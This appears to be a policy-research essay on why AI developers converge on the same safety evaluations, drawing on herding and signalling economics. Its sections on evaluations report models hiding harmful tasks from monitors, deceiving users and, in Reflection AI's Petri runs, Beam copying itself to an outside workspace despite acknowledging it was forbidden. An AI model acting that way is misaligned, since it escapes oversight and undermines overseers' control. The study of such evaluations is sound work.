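A VCT question describes a problem in a virology laboratory and offers four to ten statements about it. Guessing rarely works in the harder format, which asks for every correct statement, because four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023. By comparison, a guesser has a one in four chance on a question with four options and a single answer.

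Four developers reported VCT results between April and August 2025, starting with OpenAI. Each later developer may have copied the test after reading the previous one's card, or all four may have learned of it at about the same time and reported it when their next model was ready. The second explanation has some support, since the researchers behind the test had sent their results to the major developers months before publication. OpenAI may have been first only because it released a model in April.

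The two later adopters, Meta and Reflection AI, provide better evidence because each took several SecureBio tests at once. They share at least five: the VCT, a similar test on human pathogens, another on molecular biology, a task in which an AI agent designs DNA fragments, and BioTIER, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests about biology and answers harmless ones. The simpler explanation is that both companies dealt with the same supplier, since a company that had only noticed the VCT in a rival's card would have had less reason to choose the same set.

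Reflection AI's explanation of its choice also suggests that it wasn't copying other developers. It describes what the VCT measures, follows SecureBio's recommended format and uses a human baseline for comparison, but doesn't mention that other developers run the test. Reflection AI probably wasn't following Anthropic's lead when it ran a SecureBio test of evading DNA screening, either, because Anthropic had announced about two months earlier that it would drop its own test of that skill. Reflection AI lists much the same limitation that had discouraged Anthropic.

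The VCT changed as it spread. On 24 July 2026, SecureBio released a version with 279 questions instead of the original 322. Reflection AI ran only the 107 of these that need no images, and Beam scored 52%. In June, Meta had reported 51.9% for a variant of Muse Spark. The two scores must come from different sets of questions, because Meta published its result before the new version existed.

Beam scored 31 percentage points higher than human experts on the same VCT questions, but Reflection AI still put the model in its lowest category of biological risk. Under its policy, the company judges a release by how much danger it adds to what other open-weight models already make possible, and several of those models scored about as well as Beam. A policy of this kind gives a developer a reason to choose tests that allow comparison, but not necessarily tests that rivals have used, since Reflection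 AI ran the VCT on 12 other open-weight models itself.

The two later adoptions are therefore further evidence of a common cause, although copying may still have influenced any company's decision to approach SecureBio. There is no sign that any company was forced to adopt the test.

### LAB-Bench and BioLP-Bench

FutureHouse published LAB-Bench in July 2024 to measure how useful language models are for biology research. Safety teams then used it to assess risk, reasoning that a model able to help an honest biologist could also help a dishonest one. In its ProtocolQA section, the model must work out how to fix an experiment that followed a common laboratory protocol but went wrong. In FigQA, it interprets figures from biology papers, and in CloningScenarios, it solves multi-step genetic cloning problems.

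OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported parts of LAB-Bench in spring 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, used three parts, and Meta reported two parts three weeks later. Given the short gap, neither developer is likely to have taken the idea from the other's card. Both could have taken it from the three earlier adopters or directly from FutureHouse, whose LAB-Bench paper had been public for almost two years.

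xAI does give a reason for its choice. It wanted its biology tests to cover general knowledge, failed experiments, scientific papers and genetic cloning, and the parts of LAB-Bench fill three of those four places. It credits FutureHouse's paper and no other developer. This is what common cause would look like, although a company that had copied its rivals could write the same paragraph afterwards.

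LAB-Bench also came with human scores, so xAI didn't have to recruit biologists. Grok 4.20 matched the human score of 79% on ProtocolQA but scored below humans on FigQA, with 66% against 77%. xAI writes that the model did worse than humans on CloningScenarios too, but its own table shows the model ahead, with 67% against 60%.

By the time xAI and Meta reported LAB-Bench results, leading models were scoring near the maximum on parts of the test. In Meta's tests on SeqQA, a part about DNA and protein sequences, Muse Spark, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3%, 96.5% and 93.7% with tools. In July, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 no longer included LAB-Bench. A plausible reason is that scores had little room left to rise, which should also have made the test less attractive to developers that hadn't yet used it.

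A harder successor, LABBench2, appeared in the same month as the xAI and Meta results. According to *LABBench2* (2026), models scored between 26% and 46% lower on it than on the matching parts of the original. One cause is that models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Developers who want a harder test sometimes modify an old one before its maker does. OpenAI, for example, had already replaced the answer choices in ProtocolQA with written answers for its own use.

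BioLP-Bench, another public test of whether models understand laboratory protocols, was used for a much shorter time. Among the developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, only xAI reported it. By April 2026, xAI had dropped it, and its list of biology tests included ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench that covers similar ground. xAI gives no reason for the change. The most likely reason is that it wanted only one test of this skill, and LAB-Bench had human scores and better-known users. If those users influenced xAI's choice, xAI was partly copying them.

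### Cybench and Irregular's private challenges

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, August 2024) consists of 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a simulated computer system to reach a hidden string of text, the flag. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the right string or doesn't.

Anthropic and xAI both reported Cybench results in 2025, and Meta did so in April 2026. Meta's Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges. Meta also listed a score of 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, which it took from Anthropic's system card, and noted that Anthropic had used only 37 of the 40 challenges. On all 40, Claude would have scored between about 86% and 93.5%, depending on how many of the other three it solved, which is at least 20 points more than Muse Spark.

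Meta's footnote shows that its staff had read a rival's card and knew which cyber tests were in it, but not that they chose Cybench for that reason. They could have chosen the test first and looked for other companies' scores later. A rival's published score is more useful for Cybench than for the VCT, because Meta could run biology questions on GPT-5.4 and Gemini itself but relied on Anthropic's number for Cybench. If Meta had picked a cyber test that Anthropic had never reported, it would have had no Anthropic score to list.

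xAI's use of Cybench depends even more on what others have scored. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase cyber risk because it did not exceed the current frontier. That argument works only with a test on which the leading models have known scores. Once a few leading developers have reported a test, a follower can use it to argue that its own model adds nothing new. Adopting a test for this reason counts as copying, even though the follower may understand the test perfectly well and have good reason to want the comparison.

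Irregular's private challenges have a similar format but reached developers by a different route. OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long hacking scenarios. The model succeeded in 11% of its attempts on average and solved five of the 11 scenarios at least once. Irregular then announced in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it had started working with Meta and had tested Muse Spark on CyScenarioBench and a second set covering single skills. Muse Spark solved none of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios it was given. In November, Reflection AI used ten challenges from CyScenarioBench and 40 from the second set.

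In this case, the supplier's announcement documents the common cause. Reflection AI also explains that it values the challenges because Irregular has not released them publicly, so a model can't do well by remembering published solutions, as it could on Cybench.

### Tests that came from a competitor

In the clearest cases of borrowing, one developer adopts another's test and names the developer that made it. OpenAI devised MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to manipulate another into saying a codeword. The manipulating model may not say the codeword, and it loses if the other model guesses the word or doesn't say it within 15 turns. xAI has used the test since Grok 4, and an xAI model card calls it "OpenAI's MakeMeSay evaluation". The same card includes Anthropic's test of sycophancy, which measures how often a model changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one.

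xAI cites OpenAI's system card for the o1 model as its source for MakeMeSay, which is about as strong as public evidence of copying gets. Even so, xAI doesn't say why it chose the test, and its reasons seem to have weakened with time. Grok 4.20 won only 8% of its games, and xAI described MakeMeSay as a particularly simple benchmark that gave no cause for concern. Because the opponent in those games was one of xAI's own models, Grok 3 Mini, the result also can't be compared with OpenAI's.

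OpenAI seems to have stopped reporting MakeMeSay before xAI did, since Stanford HAI found no result for GPT-5.2. A company can therefore keep a test it adopted from another developer after that developer has dropped it, because the company's own earlier model cards include it. xAI reported WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay for the models before and after Grok 4.1, and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's testing as "largely similar" to that for Grok 4. This makes it more likely that the AI Index missed some of Grok 4.1's results.

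Anthropic went further than OpenAI by encouraging its competitors to use its tests. In June and early July 2025, the two companies ran their in-house alignment evaluations on each other's public models, and each relaxed some of the safety filters that would have interfered with the testing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reported Anthropic's side of the exercise and announced that the company was working to release three sets of materials for other developers and outside testers.

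The first test was SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and also a harmful one that it hides from a monitor. The second was Agentic Misalignment, a set of simulated workplaces in which a model could protect itself or its goal by harming its employer. The third was the agent that Anthropic used for automated behaviour audits. Bowman and colleagues explain that companies do much of the work on alignment tests internally and publish it late or never, so researchers miss each other's ideas and blind spots go unnoticed. Designing a scenario also involves more choices than any single team could explore.

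The two companies agreed to the exercise, but each brought its own tests and neither promised to adopt the other's. The release of the materials did more to lead developers to use the same tests. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, no two developers shared a named alignment test. By April 2026, Meta was reporting both SHADE-Arena and Agentic Misalignment. Meta and xAI also shared MASK, an academic test of whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. xAI was still using MASK in August, according to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

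Meta gained little publicity from Agentic Misalignment. Muse Spark scored 47.7% on the test, where lower is better, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%. Meta could have left these scores out of its summary if it had adopted the test only to look as careful as Anthropic.

The auditing agent has the best-documented history of the three. Anthropic used it for the Claude 4 models in May 2025 and in the exercise with OpenAI, then released an open-source version called Petri in October. A researcher writes a seed, which is a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for deception, sabotage and other behaviour. The UK's AISI soon adopted Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

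Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) followed on 22 January with 70 new scenarios, for a total of 181, and changes to make the simulations more realistic. It also compared models from several developers and singled out Grok 4 for deceiving users more than any other model tested. Seventy-five days later, xAI reported an audit with an internal tool "built off of Petri 2.0". The bad result may have prompted xAI to look closely at Petri, but the only evidence is the dates. xAI's published audit results cover misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and awareness of being tested, but not deception, which xAI tested with MASK instead.

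Reflection AI also used a version of Petri called Inspect Petri, with 16 scenarios of its own. In these scenarios, Beam could resist being shut down, copy itself without permission, tamper with its own evaluation or weaken human oversight. The company ran each scenario 20 times per model. The judge scored every transcript from 1 to 10, and the company counted 7 or more as a violation. Beam never resisted shutdown or weakened oversight, but in one scenario it typically copied itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could finish its job, usually after acknowledging that this was not allowed.

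Anthropic, xAI and Reflection AI now all use Petri, but they don't really run the same test with it. xAI's figure for sabotage and Reflection AI's figure for weakening oversight come from different seeds, judges and definitions of a violation. Anthropic also warns that absolute scores from Petri mean little, because they depend on how many of the seeds give the model a chance to misbehave.

xAI's use of Petri is copying in the plain sense that it took over a rival's method and cited it, though with the rival's encouragement. Reflection AI's case is harder to classify. With Petri's third version, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also maintains other testing software, so that the industry would see Petri's results as neutral. A developer that now gets Petri from Meridian Labs is using a common supplier, and it may never look at how Anthropic uses the tool.

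### StrongREJECT, a test that barely spread

StrongREJECT includes a set of harmful requests and a method for judging whether a jailbreak produced a useful answer. It is public and OpenAI uses it, but few other developers have adopted it. xAI measures jailbreaks with its own set of requests, and Reflection AI uses its own evaluations together with tests from Gray Swan.

Meta adopted StrongREJECT in April 2026 and kept the name, but rebuilt the test to measure violations of Meta's content policy. It also added attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. Under those attacks, Muse Spark produced a violation in 44.6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 31.7%. Because Meta changed the test, these figures can be compared with one another but not with the score OpenAI published for GPT-5.2.

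Meta's changes show why companies with different content policies struggle to share refusal tests. Experts may also disagree about what is harmful. Li and colleagues interviewed a benchmark maker working on mental health who found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm consistently. He needed several training sessions and repeated rounds of labelling to get usable answers.

The refusal tests that have spread between developers tend to cover behaviour that almost any company would forbid. xAI and Meta both used AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment. Meta and Reflection AI both used BioTIER, for which SecureBio defines what a model should refuse. Meta ran it on its finished product, which refused 98% of the dangerous requests, while Reflection AI ran it on Beam itself, which refused 64.6%.

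### What the tests that spread have in common

Free availability helps a test spread, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. LAB-Bench, Cybench and Petri are freely available, and all three spread. BioLP-Bench is also freely available, but the only developer known to have reported it no longer does. SecureBio licenses the VCT and Irregular keeps its challenges private, yet both suppliers have gained customers. Developers could quickly start using each of the tests that spread, either by downloading it or by hiring someone who already knew how to run it.

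A human baseline seems to matter most in biology, where a percentage alone means little to a reader or to a safety team without a virologist. xAI lists a human score beside every biology result in its table, though it warns that these baselines probably underestimate specialists working on problems they know well. It lists no human score for Cybench. A human baseline is less necessary for hacking challenges, because it is clear what breaking into a system means and a model's score can be compared with those of rival models.

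Room for improvement affects how long developers keep using a test more than whether they adopt it. The best of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested on the VCT scored 56.4%, so models could still improve on the test after six developers had adopted it. Cybench left far less room for improvement once a Claude model reached 93%, but Meta still reported it, probably because Muse Spark scored well below that. A test can be too easy for the leading developers' models and still be informative about weaker ones, which may be one reason that other developers adopt tests as the leaders drop them.

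The maker's reputation is the hardest feature to judge. Anthropic gave neutrality as a reason for handing Petri over, so it evidently thought that its ownership might put other companies off. But xAI had already built on Anthropic's version and used tests from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Competitors seem willing to use one another's tests when they are free and can be adapted.

These patterns come from a few cases chosen because they were well documented. A test that several companies report is usually better documented than one that nobody adopts. A fairer check would start with every public safety test released in a given year, note which had human baselines, known users and room for improvement, and then count how many reached a second developer.

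## Copying others when the best test is unknown

A developer may copy a rival's test because it doesn't know which test is best and thinks the rival might. Economists have two main theories of how such copying turns into herding, in which people follow others and set aside what they know themselves. In one, people follow because earlier choices can reveal what others know, and in the other, because a mistake does less damage to their reputation if their peers made it too. Both theories date from the early 1990s, before anyone tested AI models for dangerous abilities.

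### Following others for their information

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. They all start with the belief that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Suppose that 99 of the hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint favours B, but the first person's choice cancels it out, so she relies on the initial 51% estimate and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined hints make it almost certain that B is better.

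Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently described the same process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade starts when someone's best choice no longer depends on their private information. Later people can't learn anything new from that choice, so they follow the earlier choices too.

Suppose that developers choose in turn between two virology tests, X and Y, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each developer studies the tests privately and reaches a judgement that has a 0.7 probability of being right, independently of the others. It can see which tests earlier developers chose, but not the private judgements behind those choices. If the earlier choices and its own judgement together favour neither test, it follows its own judgement.

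The first developer follows its own judgement. So does the second, because even if it disagrees with the first, the two judgements balance out. The third developer can therefore infer both earlier judgements from the choices. If both favoured X and its own judgement favours Y, the probability that X is better is:

(0.7² × 0.3) / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.7

If the first two developers both choose test X, the third and all later developers choose X too, whatever their own judgement. If the first two choose different tests, their choices cancel out, and the third relies on its own judgement, as the first did.

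| First two judgements | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7² = 0.49 | Everyone chooses the better test |
| Both wrong | 0.3² = 0.09 | Everyone chooses the worse test |
| Split | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | The next two developers start afresh |

A split only postpones the outcome, so the group ends up on the worse test with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. This is better than the 30% error rate of a developer that ignores the others. But if fifteen developers pooled their judgements and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 5% of the time, because they would be using the later developers' judgements, which go unused in a cascade.

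Outsiders can easily overestimate how much evidence the resulting agreement provides. If fifteen developers had each independently judged X to be better, the odds in its favour would be about 330,000 to 1. If the first two chose X and the other thirteen followed them, the odds are only about 5.4 to 1.

These figures depend on how developers settle ties. Banerjee assumes, as in this example, that people follow their own judgement, which minimises herding. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' simplest model, they toss a coin instead. The second developer's choice then reveals less about its judgement, and the chance of ending up on the worse test rises to about 25%.

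A well-informed leader can make the group's choice worse. Suppose the first developer is right 75% of the time and the others 70%. The second developer now defers to the first even when it disagrees, and so does everyone else. The group therefore depends on one judgement and is wrong 25% of the time instead of 16%. A company with an especially good safety team could have this effect by publishing first.

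A cascade rests on so little information that a little more can break it. In the example, one public finding against X, as reliable as a single developer's judgement, would be enough to break the cascade, however many developers had already adopted X. The next developer to favour Y would find the evidence balanced and follow its own view. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public information helps when private judgements are right 75% of the time. Without public information, the group has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth choice. With an average of ten public findings by then, each no more reliable than a private judgement, the chance is 98%.

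As another remedy, Banerjee suggests that people might all agree in advance to stop the first few choosers from seeing one another's decisions. Developers could similarly draw up their lists of tests before they read each other's system cards.

### Erring in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, attribute herding to managers' concern for their reputation in the job market. A manager may ignore valuable private information and imitate other managers' investments. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for the manager.

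*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out the model, in which two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each manager is either able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. An able manager receives informative private signals about the investment, while the other kind receives only noise. After both have chosen, everyone learns how the investment turned out and revises their opinion of each manager, and the managers care only about that opinion.

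The key assumption is that able managers' information is correlated. In the version that Moreno de Barreda presents, two able managers always receive the same signal, even when it is wrong, because unforeseeable events mislead all able managers at once. So a manager who made the same mistake as a peer may still be able, but one who made a mistake alone probably isn't.

A safety team may face a similar judgement after an incident. Suppose someone uses a company's model to cause harm, and the company's safety test should have revealed the risk. The company's directors, and perhaps a regulator, ask why the team chose that test. The team can defend its choice more easily if competitors use the same test than if it chose a different one because it thought that test was better.

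The difference can be calculated from the model. Suppose half of all safety teams are able, meaning that they identify the better test 90% of the time, and the rest do no better than chance. A team is then right 70% of the time on average, as in the earlier example. One team has already chosen X, and a second team privately favours Y, so each test is equally likely to be the better one. The table shows the probability that observers would assign to the second team being able, if they assume that it acts on its own judgement.

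| Able teams' information | The team's choice | If its choice proves right | If its choice proves wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Follows the other team | 66% | 33% | 50% |
| Shared | Chooses its own test | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| Independent | Either | 64% | 17% | 40% |

If able teams share the same information, a team protects its reputation by copying another team's choice. Being right along with the other team even helps its reputation a little, because two able teams would have agreed. If able teams judge independently, agreement is no further evidence of ability, and the team has no reason to hide its own view.

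In practice, an incident may never reveal which test was better. That should strengthen the pressure to conform, because observers can then judge a team only by whether it agreed with the other team. In the example with shared information, they would give the team a 60% chance of being able if it agreed and 33% if it didn't.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding depended on the correlation. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that this is true in the simple model only when the starting odds make a manager's signal reveal nothing about the manager's own ability, which in the example means exactly even odds. If X instead starts with a 60% chance of being better, a team that favours Y will follow another team's choice of X even when able teams judge independently, because X is still more likely to prove right and being right makes a team look able. Correlation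 adds to the pressure to herd.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also describe when herding disappears. If managers know exactly how able they are and receive independent signals, the able ones act on what they know. If managers only partly know their ability, some less promising ones may contradict a predecessor just to look able, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding". An unusual in-house test could therefore reflect a safety team's independent judgement or its wish to appear independent.

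Studies of other professions differ on whether a good reputation makes people more or less likely to herd. Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, argues that people with good reputations are less likely to herd because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome harms them less. To test this, Yan compared award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability, and the overall results were consistent with the theory.

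Shao, Siponen and Pahnila (2019), in *To Calculate or To Follow Others*, surveyed information security managers at 106 organisations in Finland and found the opposite, that managers with better reputations were more inclined to discount their own information. Security managers' work resembles a safety team's because they spend money to prevent attacks whose likelihood and cost are hard to estimate. But the survey relied on a single questionnaire, and only about one in ten of the companies that received it replied. Yan's evidence on reputation is stronger because an award can change an analyst's standing without changing their ability.

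### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Few companies build leading AI models, which limits how much information can be lost in a cascade. In the worked example with virology tests, the fifth developer to choose would pick the worse test about 18% of the time. If all five pooled their judgements, the majority would be wrong about 16% of the time. Pooling would have a large benefit only with many more developers. However, a small field may strengthen the reputational motive, because developers are likely to know who chose which test.

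Developers probably do not judge tests independently, since they read the same research and buy from the same suppliers. This weakens the informational reason to copy others but strengthens the reputational one. If two developers both adopted a test purely on SecureBio's advice, their choices count as one judgement, and a third developer that disagreed would have no informational reason to follow them. When able teams rely on the same advice, they are also more likely to be right or wrong together, so a team that disagrees takes a greater risk with its reputation.

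Both models have each player choose once, whereas AI developers choose again with every new AI model and learn from using a test. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety. 60% of growers had adopted it by 1947, two years after its introduction, but only 3% were still growing it in 1949 because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. A developer can also discover from its own results that a test has become too easy. It is much harder to discover that a high score doesn't predict real harm, which would take an incident or costly trials with people. A mistaken herd could therefore last longer if the test measures the wrong thing than if it is too easy.

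The cascade model also assumes that people see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a case in which everyone sees the private signals too. People may still follow the majority, but others can learn from their contrary signals, and enough of these will eventually change the group's behaviour. AI developers publish some of their reasons. Anthropic, for example, has explained its doubts about its DNA-screening test. But in system cards, developers mostly explain the tests they ran, and rarely the ones they considered and rejected. A developer that adopted a popular test but would have preferred another might well not say so in its card.

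A developer that doubts a popular test can often run it alongside the one it prefers, so following others need not displace its own judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues also mention a finding by the economist Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. A developer chooses from such a range when it decides how much weight to give each test, but outsiders can seldom see that weight. A developer is more likely to have to choose between expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, because it may lack the specialists or the time to do both before a release.

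Developers also keep many results private. In the cascade model, everyone can see rejections as well as adoptions, but a developer that tries a safety test and abandons it may never report having done so. Suppose that two developers report X, while two others tried both tests and privately chose Y. The four developers are evenly split, but someone who reads only the system cards sees two for X and none for Y. A developer that doesn't allow for the missing rejections would copy others more readily than the theory predicts. But a developer that has privately run both tests may know more than those that chose before it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a better-informed latecomer can break a cascade.

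Finally, the cascade models leave out any direct benefit from doing what others do. AI developers benefit from using the same tests, such as Cybench, because they can compare their scores with those of rivals. Copying a test for that reason isn't herding in the economists' sense, because the developer doesn't ignore any of its own information. It should also last longer than a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity of this kind becomes more robust as more people join, while a cascade stays easy to break.

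### What the public record could reveal

None of these studies covered AI developers, so the idea that developers herd when they choose safety tests rests on theory and on comparisons with other professions. The two theories make different predictions, and outsiders could check some of them.

| Situation | Informational cascade | Reputational herding | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible criticism of a popular test appears | Developers judge for themselves again, and some drop the test | Developers tend to keep the test until their peers drop it | Later system cards |
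| The early adopters relied on the same supplier | Weaker reason to follow them | Stronger reason to follow them | Suppliers' announcements, though many contracts are confidential |
| Nobody outside the company will see the choice | Developers still follow others | Developers have less reason to follow others | Very little without access to the company |
| A popular test fails to warn of an incident | Developers reconsider the test | Teams defend themselves by pointing to common practice | Incident reports and later system cards |

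How developers respond to criticism of a test is probably the easiest to check. Researchers could list the public safety tests that at least three developers had reported, note when someone published a serious flaw in each test, and see how long each developer kept reporting the test afterwards. In a cascade, developers would be expected to drop the test soon after the criticism. If they all keep it for a year and then drop it at about the same time, reputational herding is a better explanation, unless a replacement became available at that point.

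Developers might also keep a flawed test because they want comparable scores. Researchers could separate this motive from reputation by looking at tests that share a name but don't produce comparable results, such as the different versions of Petri. If developers choose tests with well-known names even when they can't compare their scores, comparability can't be the reason, but reputation or convenience might be.

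Outside biology, developers' tests overlapped so little in 2025 that a cascade covering all safety tests is unlikely. Developers may still have herded on particular tests. The VCT is the most obvious candidate, but the system cards don't show whether any developer that adopted it privately preferred a different test.

Both theories depend on a developer's private preference between tests, which is the hardest thing to observe. A developer that follows its rivals and agrees with them will publish the same list as one that follows them against its own judgement. A company could find out which it was doing by having its evaluators rank the available tests before they read any rival's system card, and comparing the rankings with the final choice. Researchers could also run an experiment in which safety staff from several companies choose between unfamiliar tests. They would tell a random half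 what other developers had chosen, and tell a random half of each group that their peers would see their choice. If staff followed others just as often when their choice was secret, they would be doing it for the information. If they followed mainly when their peers would see, reputation would be the likelier motive.

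## Signalling safety and protecting a reputation

Herding arises when developers are unsure which test is best. When a developer knows how safe its model is but outsiders don't, it may instead choose tests for their effect on the people who read the results. Economists have studied how people convince others of something those others can't see, and their work helps explain when outsiders should believe a published safety test.

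### When passing a test is informative

Michael Spence described the basic condition for a signal to work in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't observe how able an applicant is, but a degree can convince them if able people find it easier to get one. The degree works as a signal even if the applicant learned nothing useful.

Suppose that passing a demanding safety test earns a developer trust worth 5, for example in extra sales. Passing costs a safe developer 2, because its model needs little extra work. It costs an unsafe developer 8, because it has to rebuild its safeguards and delay the release.

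| Developer | Reward for passing | Cost of passing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Unsafe | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Unsafe, after training to the test | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At first only the safe developer takes the test, so outsiders can infer from a pass that the developer is safe. The condition is that the reward lies between the two costs:

cost to a safe developer < reward < cost to an unsafe developer

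A high cost alone doesn't make a test a signal of safety. If the test cost both developers 4, both would take it, and outsiders would learn only that both could afford it.

In the last row, the unsafe developer trains its model on questions like those in the test. Its cost falls to 3, both developers take the test, and outsiders learn nothing from a pass. The safe developer may still have to take the test, at a cost of 2, because outsiders could treat a missing pass as a bad sign. If customers noticed the training and the reward fell below 3, the unsafe developer would stop taking the test and outsiders could learn from a pass again. But customers have little way of checking what a developer trained on.

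SecureBio's refusal to let developers redact unfavourable findings comes fairly close to meeting Spence's condition, since a developer with a worse model has more to lose by accepting that rule. A developer's in-house score on a public benchmark is weaker evidence. Low scores on dangerous-capability evaluations are weaker still, because a developer can get them simply by testing badly.

### Why developers can stay silent

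Spence's argument is about what developers do to earn trust. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who can prove their product's quality but may also say nothing. They argued that buyers would take silence as a sign of poor quality, so nearly every seller would disclose.

Suppose a developer's score on a safety test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model. Outsiders know that the developer ran the test, and the developer can withhold the score but can't lie about it. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average score of 50, so developers with more than 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and then those above 12.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

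The argument no longer holds in full if disclosure is costly or outsiders don't know whether the developer ran the test.

| Situation | Developers that stay silent |
|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and everyone knows the developer ran the test | Only those scoring 0 |
| Disclosure costs as much as losing 10 points of reputation | Those scoring below 20 |
| Disclosure is free, but there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test | Those scoring below about 41 |

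Both problems affect AI developers. Publishing details of a test can help attackers, leak questions into training data or reveal commercial secrets. There are also hundreds of public safety benchmarks, and nobody expects a developer to run them all, so a missing score may only mean that the developer preferred another test.

Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that buyers agree on what counts as good news. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, describes why this assumption often fails for AI. A typical finding is that a model did something dangerous under certain conditions. People who were already worried notice the danger, while sceptics notice that the testers set up the conditions. If readers can't agree on whether a published result is bad, they can hardly agree on what to infer when a developer withholds one.

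If Grossman and Milgrom's argument held in full, developers would have filled most of the AI Index's safety table, but it is nearly empty. Some developers may not have run the tests at all, and this uncertainty makes it safe for others to withhold poor results.

### Choosing which results to show

A developer that can run many tests and publish the best results doesn't need to lie to mislead. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each with an even chance of a flattering result. The chance that at least one flatters is:

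1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

The chance that at least two do is 81%. Real tests are not fully independent, so these figures are somewhat too high.

Choosing which results to publish also makes an accurate score less informative. Suppose a safe model gets a good result on 70% of tests and an unsafe one on 30%, and that outsiders initially think the two are equally likely. If the developer commits to one test in advance and gets a good result, the probability that its model is safe rises from 50% to 70%. If it runs five tests and publishes only a good result, the probability rises to just 55%, because an unsafe model would get at least one good result 83% of the time.

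Developers can also choose which version of a model to report on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the paper behind the checklist that Reed and colleagues used, warns against publishing results only for models with safeguards on. Those results understate how dangerous a model would be if someone later found a jailbreak.

Reuel and colleagues propose that evaluation reports address the "file drawer" problem, in which unwelcome results go unpublished. An evaluator would say whether it had tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and what legal or strategic constraints had limited publication. It could also write its plan before testing and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that doesn't reveal the plan but would no longer match if anyone changed it. When the evaluator later released the plan, readers could check which planned tests were missing from the report.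 A developer could still run trial tests before committing to a plan, so this would reduce selective reporting but not end it.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests a different check, which is to require a model card to agree with the developer's usage policy and with the licence, which has legal force. This would make it harder for the developer to keep up a selective account. It may work better for permitted uses than for test scores, which a licence has no obvious reason to mention.

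### Who reads the results

The same score can please one audience and worry another. A high score on the VCT might impress a biotechnology company, but it suggests to a regulator that the model could help someone misuse biology. Business customers may also want evidence that a model won't leak data or embarrass them. Investors may welcome a hacking test that shows how capable a model is, as long as they don't expect it to delay the release. Safety staff and job applicants can judge a system card in more detail than most customers, and they can leave or apply elsewhere if they find it unconvincing.

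*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several ways a reputation for safety could benefit a company. The company might earn a "trust premium" that attracts customers, partners and talented staff. It could also influence how governments design regulations, and a strong record could protect it after an incident. These benefits are plausible, but the brief doesn't measure them.

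Rating projects turn scattered documents into a grade that other audiences can use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with seven outside experts as reviewers. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Some of the Index's indicators reward companies for using the same tests or doing well on them. One part of the grade draws on four shared sources of benchmark results, including Stanford's HELM Safety. Another covers dangerous-capability evaluations, trials with human participants and outside testing. OpenAI led that part because of its broader set of evaluations and work with outside testers. The Index also advised xAI to test whether its models could automate AI research, and Mistral to improve its weak benchmark results.

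A company that followed such advice would come to resemble its rivals even if its staff never read the rivals' system cards. It is unclear how much companies care about the grades, but five of the nine, including Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai, thought it worth some effort to answer the survey used in the grading.

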